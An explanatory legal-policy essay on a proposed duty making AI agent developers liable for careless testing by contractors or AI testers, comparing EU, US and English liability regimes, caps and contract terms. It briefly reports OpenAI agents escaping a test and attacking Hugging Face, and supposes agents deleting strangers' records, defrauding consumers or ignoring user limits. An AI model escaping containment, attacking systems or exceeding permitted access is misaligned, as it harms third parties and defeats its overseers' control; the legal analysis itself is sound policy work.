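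If the developer owes only a renewed duty, it can expect to pay $100,000 if it sends the update and nothing under the duty if it does not. Ordinary negligence law reduces this incentive to withhold the update, because a developer that knows about a serious fault and leaves it in place is probably careless. But the victim has to prove what the developer knew, which may be very little if the developer avoids looking for faults.

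A continuous duty would make the developer prefer to send the update, because leaving the fault in place could now cost it up to $1 million. The EU's product liability rules similarly continue to apply after the first sale if the manufacturer still controls the software.

A continuous duty could lead to hasty repairs. Courts should therefore judge an urgent update by what a careful team could do in the time available, such as trying it on a small share of jobs first and keeping the old version ready to restore. They should also not treat the repair as an admission that the developer was careless with the earlier version. American courts already generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

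Downloaded agents are a harder case because the developer can only publish a better version, and under a renewed duty that would create new liability. One compromise is to hold the developer liable only for its own carelessness when it publishes a free update that does nothing but repair a safety fault. A victim of a contractor's careless repair could then have no claim against the developer, but without the compromise the developer might not publish a repair at all.

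## What would the duty add to existing liability law?

A fitness duty changes the result of a claim only if the developer could otherwise avoid paying by showing that someone else did the careless work. In the European Union, new rules will soon remove that defense when an agent injures a person or destroys private property or data, but they don't cover a business that loses its records. The duty's effect is less certain in the United States, largely because courts have not settled whether software is a product.

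### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, usually without requiring proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies it to software, including AI systems, and treats developers as manufacturers. An agent counts as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date.

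Suppose the office agent deletes a stranger's private tax records instead of business records, and the stranger pays a specialist to restore them. He has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his loss. He does not have to show how anyone tested it. The developer cannot avoid liability by blaming the testing firm, because a third party's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the defect is in a component, such as a model the developer bought from another company, he can claim the full amount from either company.

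The developer has a defence if it can prove that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence fails here because an ordinary permissions test would have revealed the defect. It is also harder to establish than reasonable care. If one research group had published a test that no company yet used, a developer might have taken reasonable care without running it, but could hardly claim that the defect was impossible to find.

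The fitness duty would therefore give this stranger almost nothing new. It might matter to the developer, which will want to recover what it paid from the testing firm. The directive lets a company that has paid a victim pursue others liable under it, such as component makers. A firm that only runs tests is not liable under the directive, so the developer would need a term in its contract with the firm or a claim under national law.

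### Businesses, lost money and experiments

The directive gives the stranger in the original example no claim, because the agent destroys business records. It compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. The European Union excluded such data partly to avoid too many lawsuits. The stranger would have to sue under ordinary national law, where a careful developer may be able to blame its contractor. This is the clearest gap in Europe for a fitness duty to fill.

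The directive also does not cover purely economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. It reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

The fitness duty would not fill this gap by itself, because it changes whose carelessness counts but does not address which losses negligence law compensates, a question Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of his examples, a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a consumer, and existing American negligence law gives the consumer no claim against the developer. He proposes that courts recognise a duty where the agent's conduct would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it.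 Courts would need to take that step before the fitness duty could cover a fraud that resulted from a contractor's carelessness.

Internal use is harder to classify. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but only a product that someone sells or first uses commercially within the EU is covered. An agent that a Dutch company builds for its own accounts department is probably covered, while a model that escapes from a test in California probably is not.

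The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test in this way. Hugging Face is a company, so the directive would not have helped it anyway. *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's head wanted a way to hold careless companies accountable but said he was not going to court at that point. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was describing liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The fitness duty would also miss these cases unless it began before release.

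### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

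Even if it had passed, a developer could often have avoided liability by blaming its contractor. The presumption covered the fault of the defendant and of anyone for whose behaviour the defendant was responsible, but national law would still have decided who those people were. In Germany, for instance, a company is liable to its customers for the faults of contractors it uses to perform a contract, but generally not to people it has no contract with.

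In October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari thought the existing AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the Parliament believed neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large companies' experiments went wrong.

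A single EU member state could try to adopt the fitness duty without waiting for EU legislation. The product liability directive forbids national rules that give victims of defective products more or less protection than it does, but it allows liability on other grounds, and a rule about careless work should qualify. The version with a reversed burden of proof is riskier, because the victim has to prove only that the agent was unfit, and a court might regard that as, in effect, liability for a defect.

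### What a Californian developer can still argue

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026. If an AI system is alleged to have caused harm, a company that developed, modified or used it may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity", so it can still blame the firm that tested the system. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

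A developer that chose and checked its testing firm sensibly can still rely on California's general negligence rule and pay the stranger nothing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that rule in its analysis of the bill.

A contractor's fault can also reduce what a careless developer pays. Suppose an agent running warehouse equipment injures a visitor, who has $100,000 in medical bills and $200,000 in damages for pain and suffering. The jury puts 25% of the fault on the developer and 75% on its testing firm. Since 1986 California has made each defendant liable for all of the financial loss but only for its own share of the pain and suffering, so the developer would owe at most $150,000.

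Under a non-delegable duty, it would probably owe the full $300,000. In *Srithong v Total Investment Co.* (1994), a California appeal court held that a building owner with such a duty could not use the 1986 rule to shift part of the damages to its roofing contractor.

AB 316 is somewhat more useful to the victim if an AI system did the testing. The developer can hardly assign a share of fault to software, and if the victim alleges that the testing system helped cause the harm, the developer also cannot argue in its defence that the system acted autonomously. But the victim still has to show that the developer was careless to rely on the system, and the fitness duty would remove that step.

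### Other American statutes and bills

Two state laws deal specifically with frontier AI: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer cannot shed these obligations by hiring an outside evaluator, but neither law gives victims a right to damages. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

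SB 53 might still help a victim indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework commits a developer to a particular test, a victim could argue that the law now requires that test and that section 424 of the Restatement therefore makes the duty to run it non-delegable. This argument is untested, and because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, it would not normally cover a permissions test for an office agent.

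The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let victims sue AI developers under product liability principles. If courts judged the finished system, as they do with other products, a contractor's mistake would seldom excuse the developer. The bill would then make much of the fitness duty unnecessary.

Congress could also override state law. In April 2026, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported that no federal law yet assigned responsibility for an AI disaster. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that June that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and a pending Illinois bill, and two members of Congress had their own bipartisan draft. A state's fitness duty would survive a federal law only if Congress left room for negligence claims.

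### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on either point. In October, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, and any duty does little for claimants if the developer cannot pay them.

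If other courts follow the Florida judge, the fitness duty will add less to existing law in America. In *Vandermark v Ford* (1964), Ford left the final inspection and adjustment of its cars to its dealers. Chief Justice Traynor, who later decided *Maloney v Rath*, held that Ford could not delegate its duty to deliver cars free from dangerous defects. Ford also could not escape liability by tracing a defect to a component made by another company. A developer whose testing firm skips the last check is in much the same position as Ford. Since 1969 California has given bystanders the same protection as buyers.

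But one trial judge's ruling does not settle the law. Ramakrishnan observes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. He adds that even if agents are products, product liability would not cover harm from internal use, stolen models and many open-source releases.

In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in 2025 allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety testing. Ordinary negligence already covers that claim because it concerns the company's own conduct. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more negligence suits in San Francisco in October 2026.

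In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such disputes tend to depend on what the developer could have foreseen and whether it had a duty to warn, and a rule about contractors would not settle either question. The fitness duty would probably have changed little in the chatbot cases. It is more relevant to agents that developers prepare with outside testers and other companies' training environments.

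### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence partly because it has the widest scope. It covers the cases that product liability would miss, as well as those where a model works as designed but a developer carelessly gives it to dangerous people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that negligence is harder to prove while safety norms are still forming. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

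His other main argument concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose an agent that finds security flaws would earn its developer $20 million and save the public $100 million, but would cause $30 million of harm to strangers even if everyone were careful. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the agent, and society would forgo a net gain of $90 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would not be liable for that harm, so it would release the agent.

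However, the example depends on the $100 million public benefit. Without it, releasing the agent would leave society $10 million worse off, but a careful developer would still profit from the release under negligence law. Nobody can say in general which case is more common. The fitness duty gives the same result as negligence in both cases, because it also imposes no liability when all the work was careful.

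By contrast, Weil proposes in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* to treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and hold developers strictly liable. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. Under his rule, the stranger would recover damages whether the testing firm skipped the test or ran it perfectly. But the court would first have to accept that the agent was dangerous enough, which is doubtful for one that tidies archives.

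Strict liability for AI developers gained support after the attack on Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American tort law already has a suitable category, ultrahazardous activities. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers only when harm reaches one of four thresholds: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion of property damage. Under the bill, a developer could not avoid liability for a catastrophe by blaming a contractor, but the stranger's lost records would fall far below these thresholds. The model bill and the fitness duty could therefore coexist.

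Kahn mentions that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. The last is plausible, since a developer that must pay for any harm its customers cause with an agent may prefer to do the work itself and keep the revenue.

### Enterprise liability and certification

Enterprise liability charges a business with the typical costs of its activity. *The Deterrence Case for Comprehensive Automaker Enterprise Liability* (Logue, 2019) proposed making carmakers pay for the economic losses from every crash of their vehicles, whether or not the car was defective or anyone was careless. A comparable rule for AI could apply to listed uses. If these included deleting stored files, the stranger would recover damages without any inquiry into the testing.

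Such a rule suits driving well because a crash is easy to recognise and it is usually clear which cars were in it. It suits office work less well. If three agents and two employees edited a set of accounts that later proves wrong, a court may struggle to say whose activity caused the loss. Legislators could reasonably start with self-driving cars and leave office agents under a rule based on care.

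Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would give developers more protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes private certification bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers could join voluntarily, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

Nobody misused the agent in the running example, so this protection would not apply, and the stranger would be left with ordinary negligence. The protection would matter if a user had tricked the agent into wiping the stranger's files and the testing firm had carelessly skipped the test for that trick. The fitness duty would give the stranger a claim against the developer, and Ball's plan would remove that claim. A legislature that wanted both the duty and the protection could make the protection depend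 on whether the developer's contractors had also done the certified work carefully.

The table compares these regimes. For the fitness duty it assumes the ordinary burden of proof.

| Regime | Whose fault counts | What the victim must prove | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer's, including its employees' | Carelessness by the developer, and that it caused the loss | Anyone foreseeably at risk, mainly from injury and property damage |
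| EU product liability | Nobody's | A defect, and that it caused the loss | Individuals, but not for business data or purely economic loss |
| Strict liability (Weil) | Nobody's | That a sufficiently dangerous AI system caused the loss | Anyone who suffers the kind of harm that makes the system dangerous |
| Enterprise liability (Logue's model applied to AI) | Nobody's | That a listed use caused the loss | Anyone harmed by a listed use |
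| Certification (Ball) | The developer's | The same as in negligence | The same people as in negligence, except victims of misuse if the developer is certified |
| Fitness duty | The developer's and that of anyone doing its work, with AI systems' work judged by the same standard | Careless work on the agent, and that it caused the loss | The same people as in negligence |

### Who would gain from the duty?

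The fitness duty would mainly help a victim when the developer was careful, someone working for it was not, and product liability does not cover a loss that negligence law would compensate. In the EU, the victims with such losses are mostly businesses. In America, they are those in states that treat agents as services, and in England, almost anyone harmed by software that is not part of a physical product. The duty would also stop a partly careless developer from passing some of the damages to its contractor, as in the warehouse example.

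Some of these people would gain little from a non-delegable duty. If the testing firm has enough money or insurance, and a court accepts that the firm owed the stranger a duty of care, he can already recover from the firm. He would gain a second company to sue and would no longer have to find out which of the two made the mistake.

The duty would add most to existing law when an AI system did the testing. Without the duty, an injured stranger who cannot show that the developer was careless to trust the system has nobody to claim from, because there is no testing firm to sue and no employee whose carelessness the developer is liable for.

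## Would the duty be fair to developers, contractors and victims?

The fitness duty can make a developer pay when it has done nothing wrong. In the running example, the developer has to compensate the stranger because someone at a reputable testing firm skipped part of a test.

### Paying for someone else's mistake

It is hard to say what this developer should have done differently. It could have repeated the whole test itself, but then it would have had no reason to hire the firm. Another developer might take the same care, have better luck with its contractor and pay nothing. Gard, which insures shipowners, accepts that many people might see the shipping rule as an "unfairly heavy responsibility".

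The duty can also seem to penalise companies for recognising their limits. A company without security specialists is right to hire contractors who have that expertise, but the more specialised their work is, the less of it the company can check. In *The Muncaster Castle*, the Court of Appeal thought it absurd to impose a duty that a careful shipowner could hardly ever discharge.

The argument for excusing those who hire specialists is weaker for a frontier developer than for a shipowner. The Court of Appeal excused owners for contractors' mistakes in specialist work, but not for mistakes in the owners' ordinary business. Testing agents is a normal part of building them, so a frontier developer might be liable even under that court's reasoning.

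### What the developer could choose and the stranger could not

The rest of the objection stands, because the developer is not to blame. But the stranger isn't to blame either, and he bears the whole loss if the developer owes him nothing and the testing firm cannot pay. Supporters of the duty prefer, for several reasons, that the developer bear it.

The developer's choice of firm is a weaker reason to hold the developer responsible than the other options it had, because it chose well and the test still went wrong. It could have hired a firm with good insurance, paid for a second check of the riskiest permissions, or released the agent without the power to delete files, while the stranger could do none of these things.

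The developer also profits from the release, but so do the deployer and the testing firm. The developer profits just as much when everyone has been careful, yet the fitness duty would not make it liable then. Taken alone, the argument from profit therefore supports strict liability. To explain why liability should require carelessness, a supporter of the duty has to add that the stranger was wronged, not just unlucky, and that somebody committed this wrong while doing the developer's work.

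The developer can write the contract and ask the firm for an indemnity, proof of insurance and a record of every check. The stranger has no dealings with the firm, so cannot ask for these protections. This is probably the best of the replies, but it fails if the firm refuses the terms or goes bankrupt.

Finally, the developer can insure against the loss. In *Escola* (1944), Justice Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and have the cost "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* applies this passage to AI companies. But the stranger's lost files are business records, which he could have insured or backed up himself. Between two businesses, the insurance argument barely favors either side. It is much stronger when an agent injures someone who has little insurance of their own.

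Kolt suggests allocating liability among the companies that design, deploy and use agents by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This is more practical than relying mainly on blame, because each company could then point to the agent's autonomy. In the running example, the testing firm was best placed to prevent the loss, and the developer is probably best placed to pay for it. That favours making the developer pay the stranger first and then recover the money from the testing firm.

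*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment in which more than a third of 199 American mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself. In a case about deleted business data, one juror gave the system 65% of the fault and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it.

The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts where jurors had assigned fault to the system, the victim or the user ended up with some of its share. Many jurors had only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the victim or the user received more fault than that scaling would explain.

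In most American states, a victim found 20% at fault loses at least 20% of the damages. The stranger did nothing that jurors could blame, except perhaps failing to keep backups, but other victims will have done more. If the law treats an AI tester's bad work as the developer's own, jurors have less reason to blame anyone else, including the victim.

### Passing the bill to the testing firm

Suppose English courts have accepted the fitness duty and the developer has paid the stranger's £2 million loss in full. The testing firm's fee was £50,000.

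Under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, anyone liable for damage can recover a contribution from others liable for the same damage. The court sets an amount that is "just and equitable" given the other party's responsibility, and it can order a complete indemnity. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* explains that responsibility for the damage should carry the most weight and that factors which did not help cause it should play only a limited role. A careful developer could therefore expect to recover the full £2 million. If it had pressed the firm to finish in half the time the test needed, the court might make it bear part of that sum.

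If the developer settles with the stranger in good faith, it can claim a contribution without proving that it was liable, as long as the facts the stranger alleged would have made it liable.

However, the Act applies only if the firm is also liable to the stranger. A court might decide that the firm owed its duty of care only to the developer, in which case the developer would have to sue for breach of contract. The Act preserves contractual indemnities, but also clauses that limit or exclude contribution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, give the same warning about a hospital trust that wants to recover from the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool.

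The table shows who finally bears the loss, ignoring legal costs.

| Situation | Developer | Testing firm | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can pay and owes a full indemnity | £0 | £2,000,000 | £0 |
| The contract caps what the firm owes the developer at its fee | £1,950,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| The firm is insolvent and uninsured | £2,000,000 | £0 | £0 |
| The firm is insolvent and uninsured, and there is no fitness duty | £0 | £0 | £2,000,000 |

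If an AI system did the testing, the developer can seek to recover its losses only from the company that supplied it, and the supplier's terms may allow little recovery. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, disclaim any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. They exclude damages for lost data and limit other liability, including for negligence, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic promises to indemnify customers only against claims that its services or their outputs infringe intellectual property.

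Insolvency is more complicated when a third company was also careless. Suppose the deployer approved the list of deletions without reading it, and a court puts 40% of the fault on the deployer and 60% on the insolvent testing firm. American courts usually divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their own fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes a case in which shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. Applied mechanically here, that method would make the deployer pay all the damages, because the developer's own share of the fault is zero.

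That would defeat the purpose of the duty. A better model is the American rule for employers, who take on all of a careless employee's share. The developer would then bear the firm's 60% and the deployer its own 40%.

Some legislators think it fairer for each company to pay only for its own fault. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability this way between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. Such a rule protects careful companies, but if it also applied to an insolvent testing firm, the victim would bear that firm's share of the loss.

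### A claim far larger than the fee

A full indemnity may be unfair to the testing firm. It was careless, but £2 million is 40 times its fee, and a single mistake could put it out of business. A charity that evaluates agents for free could not accept that risk.

The contract between the developer and the firm can reasonably cap the firm's liability to the developer. The developer knows about the cap when it signs and can weigh it against the price. The cap doesn't reduce what an injured stranger can recover, because the fitness duty still lets him recover in full from the developer. It would also reduce the kind of circular litigation that arose from the indemnities American stevedoring firms owed to shipowners. A firm that knowingly certifies tests it never ran should lose the cap's protection.

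The cap does not stop the stranger from suing the firm directly. In *Midland Silicones v Scruttons* (1961), stevedores who damaged a drum of chemicals could not use the $500 limit in the carrier's bill of lading, because they were not parties to that contract. The stranger also never agreed to the testing firm's cap. The firm should therefore ask the developer to reimburse it for anything it has to pay above the cap. A developer with enough money has little reason to refuse, because the fitness duty already makes it liable for the same loss.

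### Small companies, free weights and compulsory evaluators

Suppose three people build a bookkeeping agent on a large developer's model. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position a "squeezed middle", because their customers may hold them liable while the model's developer refuses to share the risk. The fitness duty is less demanding for them than it may seem, because it doesn't make them responsible for the model's original training.

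The main difficulty arises when both companies are at fault. Suppose a stranger loses £2 million, the small company and the model's developer are each half responsible, and the stranger sues the small company. It pays him the full £2 million and should get £1 million back from the developer. But if it pays £40,000 a year for the model, terms like Anthropic's could cap its recovery at £40,000, leaving it to bear £1.96 million of the loss.

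The unfairness here comes from the supply contract rather than the duty. A legislature could forbid large developers from using standard terms to limit small customers' contribution claims. It should not exempt small companies from the duty, because a stranger's loss is the same whatever the size of the company that caused it. Ramona Rath was a private motorist, and the California Supreme Court still held her liable for her mechanic's negligence. A small company that cannot afford the risk can release an agent that reads the books without changing them.

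Someone who publishes an agent's weights for free has a stronger case against the duty, because they have no sales revenue to pay for insurance and no customers to share the cost. The publisher still chose the testing firm, but that was the weakest of the replies. Publication also benefits the public, since anyone can study the weights and find faults that the testers missed.

Giving a product away does not always excuse its developer. The developers who arguably owed duties in *Tulip Trading* worked on open-source software. Also, some publishers of free model weights are large companies that expect to gain in other ways, such as by selling cloud services.

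The duty could sensibly exempt universities, charities and hobbyists that publish without commercial benefit, while leaving them liable for their own negligence. Some victims may still go uncompensated for the sake of open research. If a university's agent destroys a stranger's records, the stranger loses as much as any other victim, but may receive nothing if the university was careful and only its tester was careless.

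The duty's fairness is also doubtful when the law requires an outside evaluation. If the developer can pick an evaluator from an approved list and negotiate the contract, it is in much the same position as if the evaluation were voluntary. But if a regulator assigns the evaluator and forbids the developer to interfere, the arguments from choice and contract no longer apply. The arguments from profit and insurance remain, but they would apply even if the evaluator had been careful. The developer should then answer only for its own part in the process, including giving the evaluator accurate information and acting on the results.

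But a developer should not be able to use the official evaluation as an excuse for bad work elsewhere. According to the CML CMI Database, the Court of Appeal said in *The Muncaster Castle* that if the superintendent had been careless, it would not have helped the owner that the classification surveyor had also missed the bad work. Likewise, a developer whose own contractor skips the permissions test should remain liable even if the official evaluator also misses the fault.

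### Should developers have a carrier's cap?

Carriers accepted their duty alongside a cap on damages and an exception for navigation errors. The exception is a poor model for AI agents because it was part of a bargain, and strangers harmed by those agents never agreed to such a bargain.

A cap is easier to defend. A badly fitted valve cover floods one ship, but a fault that a skipped test would have revealed is in every copy of the agent and could destroy records in thousands of offices in the same week. *Acting with AI* warns that unless courts have a method for dividing fault, either victims will go unpaid or developers will face "radically unpredictable exposure" that discourages innovation. With a cap, the developer at least knows the most it could have to pay.

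Capping a developer's total liability would protect it against mass losses, but victims would bear any loss above the cap. Suppose 10,000 strangers lose £5,000 each, for a total of £50 million. If the cap is £10 million, each victim receives £1,000 and bears the other £4,000. A cap of £5,000 per victim, closer to the Hague Rules' limit for each package, would let everyone recover in full, but the developer would owe the whole £50 million.

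Caps can also leave victims with shockingly little, as the fund for the *Colima* claimants did. A shipper can avoid the Hague Rules' limit by declaring a higher value for the goods, but people cannot declare the value of their records to a developer they have never heard of.

However, the *Colima*'s owner could limit its liability only because it was not personally involved in the fault, and AI law could draw the same distinction. A cap could limit a developer's liability for its contractors' carelessness, but never for its own. The cap should not apply to claims for death or injury, and the developer should have to show that it has insurance or funds up to the limit.

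A cap under these conditions seems a fair exchange. Without the fitness duty, the strangers in the example would have no claim against a careful developer, so £1,000 each from the developer is an improvement. A legislature would still have to revise the figure regularly, because inflation can destroy most of a fixed limit's value, as it has with the Hague Rules' original limit.

### Can terms of service exclude the duty?

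AI companies' terms already put much of the risk on users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as of November 2025. None of the six gave any assurance of quality, even to paying customers. All six made users liable for the outputs without explaining how users could control them. A user can change the prompt, but the provider chooses the model and adds its own instructions.

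Terms for agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions of its personal agents, called Dots, and for supervising them appropriately. This is partly fair, because the user decides which accounts and files an agent may open. It is much less fair if a Dot ignores the user's limits because a contractor skipped a test.

None of these terms can take away the stranger's claim, because he never accepted them, but they can affect who ultimately bears the cost. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its services for individuals, a business that uses the services must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from that use, to the extent the law permits. If a similar clause applied in the running example, the developer could compensate the stranger and then recover the money from the deployer, even though the deployer did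 nothing wrong and had never heard of the testing firm.

The customer indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms is narrower. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs and data or to breaches of Anthropic's usage rules. The deployer's instruction to clear out old files is an input, so the indemnity might cover the stranger's claim. But it does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violations of law, and lawyers could argue about whether those include a contractor's negligence.

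A limit on a customer's claim can also hurt a company that never agreed to it. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Suppose a user accepts a similar limit of £100 that is valid in English law, and loses £20,000 because the developer and the maker of a plug-in were both careless. The user recovers the £20,000 from the plug-in maker. Under the 1978 Act, the plug-in maker can recover no more than £100 from the developer, because that is all the user could have claimed from the developer.

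A statute creating the fitness duty could void any term that makes a deployer pay for carelessness by the developer or its contractors, just as the Hague Rules void clauses that reduce a carrier's responsibility below the minimum. The developer could still recover from a deployer for the deployer's own mistakes, such as giving the agent access to every folder.

The rule should be different for customers' own losses. Consumers cannot negotiate the terms and seldom read them, so a developer should not be able to exclude its duty to consumers. A bank that buys an agent for its own accounts may sensibly accept a low cap on liability in return for a lower price. English courts can already strike down unreasonable exclusions of liability for negligence in standard terms. A small business that clicks "accept" on the same terms as the bank is closer to a consumer, and the court should consider that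 when deciding whether the cap is reasonable.

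## Would the duty make developers spend more on safety?

A developer that has to pay for its testing firm's mistakes gains a reason to prevent them. How much difference this would make depends on what the testing firm itself stands to lose and on whether the developer can tell good testing from bad.

### A testing firm with little to lose

Suppose careful testing of an agent costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss to strangers from 5% to 1%. On average, the testing prevents $4 million of harm, so it is worth its cost.

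The testing firm has $10 million of assets and no insurance. If it tests carefully, it owes nothing under negligence law. If it skimps, it has a 5% chance of being liable for the loss, but the victims can collect only $10 million. Testing carefully therefore costs the firm $2 million and saves it an expected $500,000 (5% of $10 million), so it makes more money by skimping.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, the right level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. Someone whose assets are smaller than L gives too little weight to the expected loss, p(x)L, and may spend too little on care.

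The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a defendant who took proper care is not liable for negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. In the example, the firm would need $40 million of assets for careful testing to pay for itself under negligence, and $50 million under strict liability.

Under the fitness duty, a developer with enough money would owe the full $100 million if the testing was careless. Careful testing would then save it 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, which is more than twice what the testing costs. (If it could recover the firm's $10 million, it would save $4.5 million.)

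These figures assume that the developer pays for every loss that follows careless testing. One in five of those losses would have happened even with careful testing, but if nobody can tell which ones, each victim can show that carelessness probably caused their loss. If the court can use good records to identify the unavoidable losses, the developer's saving falls to $4 million, which is still twice the cost.

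Some of this incentive already exists. Ordinary negligence law requires the developer to choose its testers sensibly and make reasonable checks, and the developer may also lose customers after an accident. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they have to pay. The duty would matter most for precautions that a court would not otherwise require of the developer itself, or that a victim could not prove were missing.

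### How a developer could get better testing

In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, Sykes (1984) analyses when a business should be liable for the people it hires, including independent contractors. The answer depends largely on whether the business can cheaply observe how carefully they work.

Suppose the testing firm charges $3 million, and the developer reruns a sample of the checks before paying. If this catches careless work four times out of five, a firm that skimps saves $2 million but loses an average of $2.4 million in fees, so it does better to test carefully. A developer that stands to save $5 million can easily afford the spot check.

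If the developer cannot observe the work, it could promise the firm a bonus for every release that causes no loss. But careful testing raises the firm's chance of earning the bonus only from 95% to 99%. Because care costs the firm $1.5 million more than it saves, the bonus would have to be $37.5 million, which is absurd for a $2 million job. A penalty of that size would not work either, because the firm could not pay it. The developer would do better to test in-house, where it can watch the work, or to hire a firm with more to lose.

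Sykes illustrates the problem with *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* (1965). A service station operator poured gasoline into a hot carburettor, the can caught fire, and he threw it onto a customer, who was badly burned. The operator was the station's eleventh in less than seven years, had little if any insurance and no assets to pay damages, and filed for bankruptcy about eight months later. The oil company owned the land, the building and the main equipment, but the court held the company not liable because the operator was an independent contractor. Sykes argues that liability would have given the company a reason to train and inspect its operators, or to close a station that could not cover the cost of its accidents.

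That last possibility applies to agents too. Suppose a niche agent would earn its developer $1.5 million before the cost of testing. Under the fitness duty, the developer would lose money on the agent even if it tested carefully, and more if it tested carelessly, so it would not release the agent. It would then spend nothing on safety, but strangers would be safer, and society would avoid a product that costs more than it is worth.

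Sykes would not extend liability to every supplier. If a customer slips in a rural shop that sells a little gasoline along with its groceries, making the oil company liable would be as wasteful as making the shop's bakery supplier liable, because each would have to investigate a business it hardly deals with. This supports limiting the fitness duty to work done for a particular release.

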